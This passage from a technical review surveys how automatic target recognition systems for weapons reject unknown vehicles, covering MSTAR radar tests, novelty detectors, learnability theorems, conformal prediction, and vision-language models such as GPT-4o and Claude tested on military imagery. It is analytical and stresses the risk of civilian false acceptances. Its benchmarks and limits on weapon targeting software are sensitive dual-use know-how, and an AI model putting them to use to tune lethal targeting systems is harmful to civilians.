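|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, visible, 1,000 m | 96.1 | 94.7 | 98.6 |
| AUROC, thermal, 1,000 m | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| AUROC, visible, 3,000 m | 89.7 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| AUROC, thermal, 3,000 m | 86.1 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| AUROC, visible, combined | 94.7 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| AUROC, thermal, combined | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Accuracy, visible, combined | 81.1 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
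| Accuracy, thermal, combined | 78.1 | 81.4 | 86.4 |

On the combined images, the new method improved AUROC over plain softmax confidence by less than the variation between runs. It improved accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, which may partly reflect a better choice of limit. Distance mattered more than the choice of method. The new method's AUROC on thermal images fell by almost 9 points as distance increased from 1,000 to 3,000 metres. Vehicles appear smaller from farther away, which Safaei and colleagues say makes it hard for the network to learn even what distinguishes the known types.

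The test also cropped each vehicle using the outline supplied in the dataset, so the software never had to find the vehicle. Even with these advantages, it got about one image in seven wrong.

Safaei and colleagues describe their study as the first to address open-set classification for ATR. That could be true only of neural-network approaches, because SAIP was already rejecting HMMWVs in 1997.

### Unknown vehicles in radar images

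Detectors raise a further difficulty because they must find a vehicle before they can reject it. YOLO is a widely used network that locates and names objects in a single pass. In the NATO paper *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO*, Meucci, Ghio and colleagues (2022) trained it on SAR scenes made from MSTAR images and tested it with both known and unknown vehicles. They developed two methods that process a trained detector's output, so that an existing closed-set detector can identify unknown targets without a redesign. This would suit armed forces that already have a detector in service. But these methods can only help with vehicles that appear in the output. A detector may treat an unlisted vehicle as background, which is harmless if the vehicle is a tractor but could hide a new missile launcher from an analyst.

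Researchers have also tested generated unknowns on MSTAR. They trained a network on nine of the ten vehicles and held out the ZSU-23, the same anti-aircraft gun that Richards used as a confuser. This is a fairly hard case because the ZSU-23 has tracks and a turret, like the T62, the T72 and several other vehicles in the library.

An ordinary network with nine possible answers got 87.5 per cent of the test images right, although it could not answer "unknown". Only about 10 per cent of the images showed the ZSU-23, so getting all of them wrong had little effect on its accuracy. Adding a tenth answer without any training examples made no difference.

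When the researchers trained the extra class on mixtures of known vehicles, the network recognised 45 per cent of the ZSU-23 images as unknown. Training it to keep each known type's features close together raised this to 77 per cent, because it left more room between the types. But the network then misclassified more of the known vehicles, and overall accuracy was still only 87.7 per cent. To limit these errors, the researchers trained a second network on the known types alone and used it to guide the first, which brought overall accuracy to 90.3 per cent.

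Richards's template method rejected 90.8 per cent of ZSU-23 images, but it named only about half of the images of vehicles in its library. The comparison is loose because that library held four vehicles instead of nine, but it suggests that rejection rates for the ZSU-23 depend heavily on how many known targets a developer is willing to leave unidentified.

MSTAR's grass may have made the neural network's task easier. Shaya recounts that Schumacher and colleagues showed as early as 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground that the training and test images shared. Similarly, if the ZSU-23 stood on grass with a distinctive brightness, a network could reject it partly because of the grass. A researcher could test this by masking the vehicle in the images and checking whether the network still labels them "unknown".

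### The best results and their conditions

The highest AUROC in Safaei and colleagues' tests, 98.6 per cent, came from visible images at 1,000 metres with five known types and three unknown ones. An AUROC that high would make rejection useful to an analyst deciding which labels to check, but it does not determine the false acceptance rate at the strict limits a weapon would need.

The trade-off is clearer in the recognition of radar transmitters, which engineers can tell apart individually by small irregularities in their signals. Adding a reject option to one recent recogniser lowered the share of known transmitters it named correctly from 97.6 to 91.8 per cent. With that option, it rejected 87.6 per cent of unknown transmitters and accepted the rest, about one in eight, as known.

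The MSTAR experiment used that benchmark's standard conditions. Liu and colleagues argue that such ideal conditions cannot show that recognition is solved, and this seems at least as true of rejecting unknown targets. Their own dataset, ATRNet-STAR, would allow a harder test. A researcher could train a classifier on ten of its 40 types in open country, then test it on all 40 in the city, factory and woodland. Openness would be 37 per cent by the 2013 formula.

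As of 2026, no rejection test of this kind seems to have been published for SAR images. Such a test would probably be hard to pass. Known vehicles in new surroundings already look unfamiliar to a network, so a limit strict enough to reject the 30 unknown types might also reject most of the ten known ones.

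## Why novelty detectors miss some unknowns and what can be guaranteed

A novelty detector's performance depends heavily on which unknown objects are present. Lincoln Laboratory's template matcher, for example, rejected the M35 truck far more often than the HMMWV. Researchers call an unknown "far" if it differs plainly from every known class and "near" if it resembles one. For a library of tanks, a motorcycle is far and an unlisted tank is near.

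### Near and far unknowns

Current benchmarks use photographs. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The near unknowns came from two collections of objects similar to those classes, and the far unknowns came from three other collections, one showing only surface textures. The table gives some of the better results, with the highest softmax probability for comparison. "Accepted" means the share of unknowns that the detector accepts when the limit is set to accept 95 per cent of known objects. All figures are percentages.

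| Detector and network | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near unknowns accepted | Far unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, ViT-B/16 | 73.5 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 51.7 |
| MDS++ (distance to class centres), ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 24.9 |
| ASH (trims the network's features), ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 63.3 | 19.5 |
| GEN (spread of the probabilities), Swin-T | 79.0 | 91.0 | 63.6 | 32.6 |
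| GEN with Shin and Kim's addition, Swin-T | 81.6 | 91.8 | 60.8 | 30.4 |

Acceptance of near unknowns was above 60 per cent in all of the study's tests on its three main networks, and the last row shows the lowest rate.

Shin and Kim explain that a far object mostly fails to activate the features typical of the class the network picks, while a near object activates them almost as a real member would. This fits the "familiarity hypothesis" discussed by Rabinowitz and colleagues, that networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An unlisted tank has tracks, a turret and a gun, so few familiar features are missing.

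Shin and Kim's addition is meant to detect smaller deviations. For each class, it measures how far the object lies from the class average along the 16 directions in feature space that are most active for that class, relative to the class's spread. If listed tanks vary widely in gun length but hardly in turret width, a deviation in turret width counts for more than an equal deviation in gun length. The addition raised the AUROC for near unknowns in all 126 combinations of detector and network, though with good detectors the gain was usually only a few points.

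Detectors based on vision-language models, which learn from captioned images, show the same gap. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), the known classes were the 100 in CIFAR-100. The detector accepted as known 60 per cent of the images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection of small photographs, but only 0.01 per cent of images of handwritten digits. Testing it only on digits would make it look nearly perfect. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports better results on near unknowns, with an AUROC of 86 per cent on one collection and 96 per cent on another.

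There seems to be no comparable benchmark for radar images. But a recogniser's earlier stages discard trees and rocks, so the unknowns that reach a military classifier probably resemble the known classes more than the average unknown does.

### What a threshold on known targets controls

Developers often have no examples of unknown objects, so they use known ones to set the minimum familiarity score for accepting an object as known. Suppose the scores of listed tanks are normally distributed, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A minimum of 6.7 rejects 5 per cent of them. If motorcycles average 3 with the same spread, the detector accepts about 3 per cent of them as known. If images of an unlisted tank average 8, again with the same spread, it accepts about 74 per cent of them.

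The developer sees the same scores for listed tanks in both cases. The limit therefore fixes the rate of false rejections, but the rate of false acceptances,

P(score ≥ limit | unknown object),

depends on scores that the developer has never seen. A stricter limit lowers this rate without revealing what it is. A limit of 10 would reject half the listed tanks and still accept 16 per cent of the images of the unlisted one.

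### Simulated and measured radar images

Even the false rejection rate holds only for known objects like those used to set the limit. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from the US Navy, the US Air Force and a contractor tested this with radar images. They trained 50 networks on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on measured images of the same vehicles. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised accuracy on some of the measured images from 11–26 per cent to 73–92 per cent.

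For four of the networks, they then measured the distance between each test image's features and those of the nearest reference image, and called the image an outlier if that distance exceeded a limit. They set the limit so that about 1 per cent of noisy simulated images should exceed it. The ranges below span the results for these four networks.

| Test images | Outliers | Correctly classified |
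|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, depression angle about 13.5–17.5° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, about 30° (two vehicle types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | – |
| Random noise | 100% | – |

The limit worked roughly as intended on images from the source used to set it. On measured images, it rejected listed vehicles at about 16 to 32 times the intended rate at the lower angles, and at an even higher rate at 30 degrees.

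The detector was also a poor predictor of the networks' accuracy. It rejected more of the clean simulated images than of the measured ones, although the networks classified the clean images better. At 30 degrees, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that outlier detection cannot replace measuring accuracy.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a covariate shift, in which known classes look different, from a semantic shift, in which new classes appear. A weapon should ideally still recognise a tank after a covariate shift and reject a truck that isn't in its library. A detector that measures only distance, like Lincoln's template matcher, cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Rainey and colleagues' test contained no radar images of unlisted vehicles, so it shows how such a detector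 treats known targets but not how often it would accept an unlisted truck.

### Objects that never become candidates

Networks that locate objects in a scene typically propose about 1,000 candidates per image and discard those with low confidence. The novelty test applies only to the rest, so it cannot flag an unfamiliar object that the network has already discarded.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard benchmark hid this problem. In one of its tests, a network trained on street scenes proposed no objects in 59 per cent of the images, and the published AUROC covered only the other 41 per cent. A detector could also gain credit for flagging a mistaken "car" as novel in a picture of camels while missing the camels.

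One benchmark counts overlooked objects and sorts unknowns by their similarity to the known classes. For a network that knows dogs and cats, near unknowns include foxes and leopards. On average, the methods tested found and flagged about 14 per cent of near unknowns. For the least similar objects, the figure was about 3 per cent with some kinds of method and 9 per cent with others. Near unknowns were easier to find but also more likely to be mislabelled as a known class. The images were everyday photographs, so the percentages may not apply to military sensors.

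A test of the rejection step alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose a network proposes 30 of 100 unlisted vehicles and the novelty detector rejects 27 of them. The detector's success rate is 90 per cent, but the system flags only 27 of the 100 vehicles because the network overlooked 70.

Overlooking a bus beside a tank could be fatal if a weapon's software is supposed to call off an attack when civilians are near the target. Overlooking a lone tractor is less dangerous, because the weapon will not attack an object it has not detected. Lowering the confidence an object needs to become a candidate would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. Older SAR systems may have less of this problem with vehicles, because their first stage detects bright spots of any kind. They would probably still miss a tent or people on foot, which reflect much less radar energy.

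### Unknowns that the tester chose

Testers can use only unknowns they have thought of and have images of. Suppose the types in a test make up 80 per cent of the unlisted vehicles a weapon will meet, and the weapon accepts 5 per cent of these. Its overall false acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 4 per cent, if it rejects all the others, to 24 per cent, if it accepts them all. In practice, testers don't know what share of the unlisted vehicles their test covers. Hiding the test from developers, as DARPA's SAIL-ON programme did, stops them from preparing for it, but the evaluators still have to think of the novelties.

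The choice matters even more if the detector learns from example unknowns. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained detectors on such examples and tested them first on other images from the same collection, then on a collection not used in training. With ImageNet as the known data, a simple detector that used all the network's features had an AUROC of 98.9 per cent in the first test and 91.7 per cent in the second. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 94.5 to 74.7 per cent. A score that used no example unknowns reached 80.8 per cent, so learning from examples had made the detector worse against new unknowns.

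This happens because the detector learns the direction in which its examples differ from known objects. Let D be the distance between a new group of unknowns and the known objects, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between the new group's direction and the learned one. The detector registers only D cos θ of the difference, so it loses

D(1 − cos θ).

If the new unknowns are 2 standard deviations away, at an angle of 60 degrees to the direction the detector measures, it registers a difference of only 1 standard deviation, and its AUROC falls from 92 to 76 per cent. Similarly, a detector trained to reject tractors and buses might pass a test on other tractors but accept an armoured lorry welded together in a workshop.

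Lee and Kang found that examples from more collections reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Using a designated set of unknowns to choose a single constant in a detector's formula caused essentially no loss, so example unknowns are safe for this limited purpose.

### When detection can be learned

These results leave open whether a better method could detect every kind of unknown. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some training method that sees only known objects gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. The same method must do this for every combination of known and unknown objects in a stated set.

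They proved that no such method exists if the set includes every possibility. The reason is overlap, where known and unknown objects can produce the same input. Suppose listed military pickups and unlisted civilian ones look identical. If 30 per cent of the pickups are civilian, the best rule accepts them all, and if 70 per cent are civilian, it rejects them all. Either way, it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The training images show only military pickups, so they are the same in both cases and lead to the same rule, however many are collected. Any rule, including one that accepts pickups at random, will have an error at least 20 percentage points above the minimum in one of the two cases.

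Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, because an unknown object may still lie in the gaps between training examples. Detection becomes learnable under the further conditions in the table below. The first three rows come from the 2022 paper, and the last comes from the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

| Condition | Does a battlefield meet it? |
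|---|---|
| Known and unknown objects never produce the same input, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough. | Not for pickups in shared use or very good decoys. |
| The known data follow one of a finite number of distributions, and for each a single classifier does almost as well as possible on both the known objects and every unknown that might accompany them. | Nobody can check this, because nobody can list the unknowns. |
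| Known and unknown objects together cover a limited range of inputs fairly evenly, and an available classifier of limited complexity makes no errors. | Probably not, since some objects are common, others are very rare, and some look the same. |
| A minimum distance separates known objects from unknown ones, and the inputs and classifier meet some technical requirements. | Plausibly for tanks and motorcycles in sharp images, but not for listed and unlisted tanks. |

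Digital images meet the requirement of a finite number of inputs. But a 64-by-64-pixel image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^9,864 forms, so learnability in this sense does not guarantee that a realistic number of training images will be enough. Fang and colleagues consider detecting near unknowns an open question and warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for the case where every unknown lies more than a distance τ from every known object. The rule is to accept an object only if it lies within τ of a training example. Suppose a recogniser measures only length, its training tanks are 6.0, 6.8 and 7.5 metres long, and τ is 0.5 metres. It accepts lengths from 5.5 to 8.0 metres. If the assumption about τ holds, the recogniser never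 accepts an unknown, and it rejects known tanks less often as it trains on more of them.

The guarantee depends entirely on τ, and choosing τ requires knowledge of the unknowns. A decoy built to the dimensions of a listed tank makes the distance almost zero. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that the absence of overlap is not enough without some minimum distance or another restriction on the data, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

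These theorems rule out a guarantee against all possible unknowns, but a detector may still do well against the ones it meets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. An adversary who builds decoys is trying to remove those properties.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a statistical method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, does give a guarantee with any classifier. It needs a set of labelled calibration images that the classifier did not train on. It assumes that a new image comes from the same source as these, so that swapping it with any of them would make no statistical difference.

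Suppose there are nine calibration images of listed vehicles. For each one, the software computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type. The results are

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70.

If a tenth image comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so the chance that it exceeds 0.70 is at most one in ten. The software therefore lists every type that the classifier gives a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the classifier gives a new image probabilities of 60 per cent for a T72, 35 for a T62 and 5 for a BMP2, the software lists the T72 and the T62. Averaged over possible sets of calibration images, such a list contains the correct type at least 90 per cent of the time. A weapon allowed to attack only T72s could hold fire whenever the list contains anything else.

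The guarantee does not apply to a truck that isn't in the library, because the correct answer is missing from every list the software could produce. If the classifier gives the truck a 97 per cent probability of being a T72, the software lists only the T72, as it would for a real T72.

Conformal prediction can also set a novelty detector's rejection threshold. With 99 calibration images of listed vehicles, the software can reject a new object if its distance from the known classes is among the five largest of the 100 distances. This wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of listed vehicles from the same source. It does not limit how many unlisted vehicles the detector accepts as known.

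New surroundings break the premise even when every vehicle is in the library. Rainey and colleagues' limit worked in much the same way, and on measured images its false rejection rate was far above the intended 1 per cent. An army could restore the premise by collecting new calibration images at each front, but it could not rely on the guarantee there until those images were labelled.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all vehicles. If 80 per cent of the vehicles are trucks and 20 per cent are missile launchers, the lists could contain the correct type for 97 per cent of the trucks but only 62 per cent of the launchers. Calibrating each type separately avoids this, but requires enough images of the rarest type.

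The same reasoning can limit false acceptances if the calibration images show civilian vehicles. Suppose a force has images of 999 different civilian vehicles from the district where it will use a weapon, and the weapon accepts an object as a target only if the object scores higher than all 999. The chance that the next civilian vehicle from the same traffic scores that high is at most one in 1,000, so 2,000 such vehicles would produce at most two false acceptances on average. The weapon might miss many real targets, and the bound would no longer hold once the traffic changed, for example if families began to flee in farm vehicles.

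### Imperfect detectors and simple checks

A novelty detector can reduce harm without any guarantee. In Shin and Kim's tests, the MDS++ detector rejected about a third of near unknowns and three-quarters of far ones, along with 5 per cent of known objects. A closed-set classifier would have rejected none. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the best of the four networks mislabelled 172 of the 1,345 measured images taken at the lower angles. The study's detector rejected 96 of these, but also 336 images that the network had labelled correctly. An analyst might find that many extra checks tiresome, but the extra rejections could be worthwhile for a weapon if missing some targets is acceptable.

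The argument assumes that the detector does not change how people use the weapon. If a detector lets through two-thirds of near unknowns, but commanders trust it enough to use the weapon where there are one and a half times as many of them, the number of false acceptances is the same as it would be without the detector.

A weapon can detect some unfamiliar conditions without a novelty detector by comparing its viewing angle, sensor settings, location and the season with those of its training data. Shaya proposed something similar for depression angles after finding the partial-library effect. Rainey and colleagues trained their networks on images from angles below 16.5 degrees, so a check of the angle would have flagged all 114 images taken at about 30 degrees. The novelty detector accepted between 5 and 21 of them, depending on the network. However, the angle check would also have discarded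 correct answers, since one network labelled 92 of the 114 correctly.

Such a check depends on the weapon's own records, not on the object's appearance, so its designers can state in advance exactly when it will stop an attack. But an unlisted truck on familiar ground, seen from a familiar angle, passes all of these checks.

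## Recognising objects from a description with vision-language models

Another way to deal with a truck that is not on a system's list of classes is to make new classes easy to add. A vision-language model, trained on captioned images, lets a user add a class by typing a description. If a new armoured lorry appeared at the front, an army could in principle start searching for it the same day, without first collecting thousands of images.

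### Scoring an image against a phrase

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the basis of many of these models. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, explain how it learns. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training takes N images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding I(i) points the same way as its own caption's embedding T(i) and away from the others. The penalty for the images is

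L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(I(i)·T(i)/t) / Σⱼ exp(I(i)·T(j)/t)],

where t is a learned constant. A second penalty swaps the roles of images and captions, and training minimises the average of the two. Given a photograph of a tank and one of a tractor, the model thus learns to match each photograph to its caption and each caption to its photograph.

To classify a new image, a user writes one phrase for each class, usually with a template such as "a photo of a tank". The model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase and picks the class with the highest score. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that CLIP correctly classifies 77 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs this way, choosing among 1,000 classes, and that newer models reach 83 to 85 per cent.

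Softmax can turn the similarities into probabilities, but, as in other classifiers, a high probability does not show that the best phrase is a close match.

### Draper's search for unexploded munitions

Open-vocabulary detection compares phrases with regions of an image, so it can find objects as well as name them. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes an early military use of it at Draper Laboratory, an American non-profit research organisation. A user without technical training can define a target just before using the system, with a few sentences, a few example images or both. In one demonstration, the system picked out two medical trucks from a row of otherwise similar trucks.

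The main test came from a US Navy competition to clear unexploded munitions from runways. A drone filmed in colour from 8 to 10 metres above the ground. The researchers wrote descriptions of the visible features of six types of munition, such as "a bomb that looks like a baseball and silver in color", and added example images of each type. The detector then marked objects in each frame and scored each one against all six types.

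Each munition stayed in view for about ten frames, so the software linked detections of the same object and averaged their scores. If an object scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 as a Rockeye bomblet over three frames, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 as a BLU97, the averages of 0.43 and 0.30 would correct the second frame's misidentification of it as a BLU97.

The table gives the results for 410 munitions on 21 runway layouts. For each type of munition, precision is the share of objects the system named as that type that really were that type, and recall is the share of munitions of that type that the system found and named correctly.

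| Munition | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shell | 36 | 100% | 28% |
| BLU26 | 100 | 94% | 78% |
| BLU63 | 19 | 90% | 95% |
| BLU97 | 59 | 42% | 59% |
| PTAB2.5KO | 95 | 69% | 72% |
| Rockeye | 101 | 69% | 67% |

Researchers often combine the two measures as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are. The system's average F1, weighted by the number of each munition, was 69 per cent. That is a good result for a model that had never trained on any of these munitions.

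The shell did worst because it has few visible features to describe. Its shape and olive colour also fit other munitions, and the system often mislabelled it as one of them. A description therefore helps only to the extent that it can express visible differences between objects. The runway was empty except for the munitions. In a stony field, a description that compared the BLU26 to "a small rock" could cause many false alarms.

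Palladino and colleagues found these weaknesses because they knew what lay on each runway. A user who types in a new class shortly before a mission has no images with known contents to test it on, so nobody knows the false-alarm rate for that class.

### Finding what the training labels left out

The strongest claim for this approach is that it can find or describe an object missing from the training labels. *DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this for camera systems meant to detect drones and identify what they are carrying. A detector finds the drone, and a vision-language model then describes it in a sentence, such as "a drone carrying a box payload". The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 5,500 captioned images, most of them computer-generated, and withheld every image of a gun from training.

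On the withheld guns, the system had an F1 of 80.4 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for a closed-set detector that had not trained on guns either. However, it often described an unfamiliar payload only as "a payload" or "an object below", so the 80.4 per cent probably includes many cases where the system detected a payload but did not identify it as a gun. Such a description is still better than calling the gun a camera, and an operator could respond by looking more closely.

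Descriptions can also be quick to update. In *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chang and Chen (2025) have a vision-language model describe a car and compare the description with a text database. Adding a new car model takes only a new entry, and recognition was nearly 20 per cent better than with CLIP. An army could add "a tank under a large metal shed" after a single report of a turtle tank from the front. This would shorten the update cycle from days to minutes if the vision-language model could recognise the tank from that description.

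It is harder to say how well this would work for a vehicle nobody has photographed before. A class can be absent from a model's training labels but present in its training data. The web contains many captioned photographs of T-72s, and Ramirez and colleagues used Wikipedia's spelling of vehicle names to draw on what their model had learned from text in earlier training. A test on Soviet-designed tanks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would recognise a tank that first appeared last month.

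### Military vehicles at one to five kilometres

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 13 models on military vehicles. Most were large vision-language models, which pass an image to a language model and can answer questions about it. These models recognise objects well but are poor at locating them, so the researchers used an open-vocabulary detector to search for anything matching "vehicle" and a large vision-language model to name each object found.

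The researchers asked the model either to name the vehicle freely or to choose from a list that included "novel". They tried each task with and without having the model describe the vehicle's features first. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, when the model described the features and then chose from the list. The images are from DSIAC, the collection of eight vehicle types that Safaei and colleagues used.

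| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 73.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 66.1 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 46.7 | 17.1 |
| CLIP | 18.4 | 14.2 | 1.4 |

The three large commercial models did well up to 2 kilometres without special training, but their accuracy roughly halved beyond that. CLIP was barely better than guessing even at 1 kilometre, so matching an image to a phrase was not enough by itself to recognise these vehicles.

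The best accuracy was 64.9 per cent on a collection of road scenes chosen to test thermal images. The advantage over an ordinary detector was smaller for thermal images than for visible ones. In simulated desert scenes, rain lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 73.3 to 66.1 per cent, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. One model labelled a tank in heavy rain as a boat, and its written explanation described a curved hull surrounded by water.

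The scores for free naming partly measure consistency. The models' names often differed from the official ones, so the researchers counted the name a model used most often for each type as correct. If a model usually called an armoured scout car a "jeep", then "jeep" was the right answer. The study also reports only accuracy, not how often a model chose "novel" for a vehicle missing from the list, which is the figure a weapon designer would most need.

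### Overhead images and long lists

The evidence from aerial images is much less favourable. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 drone and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. None had special training on aerial images. The best, OWLv2, had an F1 of 27.6 per cent. It found 21,408 of the objects and made 47,058 false detections, so 69 per cent of its detections were wrong.

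Tsourveloudis attributes this partly to training on photographs taken from the ground, which show a car's wheels and doors, whereas these are hidden from directly above. Some categories also overlap, such as "vehicle", "small car" and "passenger car", so a detector could find the right object and still lose credit for giving it a different name. Results varied widely between collections. The detector LLMDet reached 53 per cent on the easiest one but 12.5 per cent overall.

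Another detector, Grounding DINO, did much better with a shorter list of phrases. Its F1 was 0.5 per cent when it searched for all 80 categories, 5.9 per cent when it searched only for those present in each image (3.2 on average), and 7.4 per cent when it searched for these one at a time. But a user in the field does not know which categories are present, and leaving absent ones off the list made it impossible for the detector to report them by mistake.

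Changing the wording helped less. Adding "Aerial view of" to each phrase raised Grounding DINO's precision from 60 to 93 per cent but lowered its recall from 3.9 to 2.3 per cent. Adding synonyms also lowered recall.

A similar problem with long lists appears in a different task. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can check that a self-driving car is within the conditions it was designed for. A weapon might need a similar check on its surroundings. Given 232 possible conditions in one list, GPT-4o recognised 40 per cent of them. Splitting the list by kind of condition into five prompts raised the figure to 59 per cent, and adding detailed reasoning steps raised it to 73 per cent. Asking the model to re-examine its first answers lowered the figure to 36 per cent. Ünal and colleagues consider even 73 per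 cent too low for a system that works without other checks.

### Radar images

Vision-language models are trained on far fewer radar images than photographs. Ramirez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one on MSTAR radar images of ten vehicles and a geometric test object. It reached 98 per cent accuracy under the benchmark's standard conditions, as other networks also do.

After the researchers trained a version of the model on captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", it had largely lost its open vocabulary. When they asked it whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always repeated one of the captions instead of answering. One version also produced names of vehicles that do not exist, such as "D-72", apparently by combining parts of real names. Software can easily reject these names by checking them against a list, but this check does not catch a wrong name that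 is on the list.

The network most often confused the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The researchers had converted the images of these two vehicles with different software from the rest, and they suspect the network learned traces of the conversion, much as other networks learned the grass in MSTAR's images.

Whole radar scenes are harder still. *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested general and specialised models on 405 scenes averaging 7,153 pixels on each side, and found that the models still had trouble with small targets. If a model shrinks such a scene to 1,000 pixels across, a tank 14 pixels long becomes about two pixels long. Cutting the scene into pieces avoids this but removes surroundings that might help to identify the tank.

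### Newer models on military satellite images

The commercial models in Ranasinghe and colleagues' study date from 2024. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 10,738 satellite photographs of military sites, including ports, airfields and radar stations. In the table, "Absent objects" is a test that mixed ordinary questions with questions about things missing from the image. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

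| Model | Locating an object from a phrase | Judging whether a site is, for example, civilian, military or dual-use | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.9 | 30.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.8 | 49.9 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| Phi-3-Vision (small, open) | 0.4 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

GPT-5.4 was by far the best at locating objects, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write the phrases. Gemini 3 Flash scored zero at locating objects but had the highest average score over all tasks, so the zero probably reflects a mismatch in how it reports coordinates rather than a complete inability.

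Phi-3-Vision beat all the leading models at judging a site's status, although it is much weaker overall. All the images are related to military sites, so a model that nearly always answered "military" might score very well, but it would be dangerous in a weapon. A test of this ability would need many civilian sites that look military, such as the school at Minab.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but there seems to be no published comparison of the newest ones on unlisted military vehicles. They could do considerably better, as general image recognition has improved quickly.

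### Running the models on a weapon

A small drone has limited space and power for a computer, and it can't use a model that runs on a company's servers once jamming cuts the link. Lai and colleagues ran the commercial models remotely. Ranasinghe and colleagues consider large vision-language models too slow for real-time use and suggest using them to train smaller ones.

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. Ramirez and colleagues reduced the memory needed to load their model from about 30 to 3.8 gigabytes by storing its weights less precisely. Some versions of the Jetson Orin, the computer found in Russian drones, have more memory than that. Pandat and colleagues' system processes a frame in 22 milliseconds, but on a workstation's graphics processor. Draper's researchers expected to have to shrink their model for small devices.

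Faster detectors can also be less accurate. In Tsourveloudis's test, the two fastest processed 52 and 65 frames a second but had F1 scores of only 2.8 and 3.9 per cent, while OWLv2 processed 8.5 frames a second. Ünal and colleagues' best method needed instructions of about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for every image, which would be a heavy load for a computer on a drone. None of these studies reports a test on hardware that a small weapon could carry.

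### Whether the list is still closed

A user can add any phrase, but the model still compares each object with a finite list. If the list contains "tank", "truck" and "bus", a tractor gets one of those names unless the system can reject all three. Adding "something else" works poorly because its embedding reflects how people use those words in captions, not everything the other phrases leave out. Adding "tractor" works better, but someone has to anticipate that a tractor might appear.

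The system can instead require a minimum similarity, which lets it answer "none of these". Detectors already do this to discard weak matches. But it has the same weakness as other rejection scores, since an unlisted tank may match the word "tank" almost as well as a listed one. That is useful to someone who wants to find every tank, but it is a false acceptance for a weapon permitted to attack only T-72s.

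A model that writes its own description needs no list of object types, but a weapon still needs a rule for which descriptions permit an attack. Pandat and colleagues' software searches the description for keywords such as "gun". A similar rule in a weapon might permit an attack on "a pickup with a gun-like pipe on its roof". Whoever writes the rule would have to foresee both the objects and how the model might describe them.

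Because users can word descriptions freely, they can also ask for properties that no image can show. A model will compute a similarity score between a photograph and "enemy supply truck" just as it does for "green truck", although an enemy's truck may look the same as a farmer's. If the captions in its training data mention supply trucks mostly beside pictures of large green vehicles, the model will tend to select large green vehicles, whether or not they are military.

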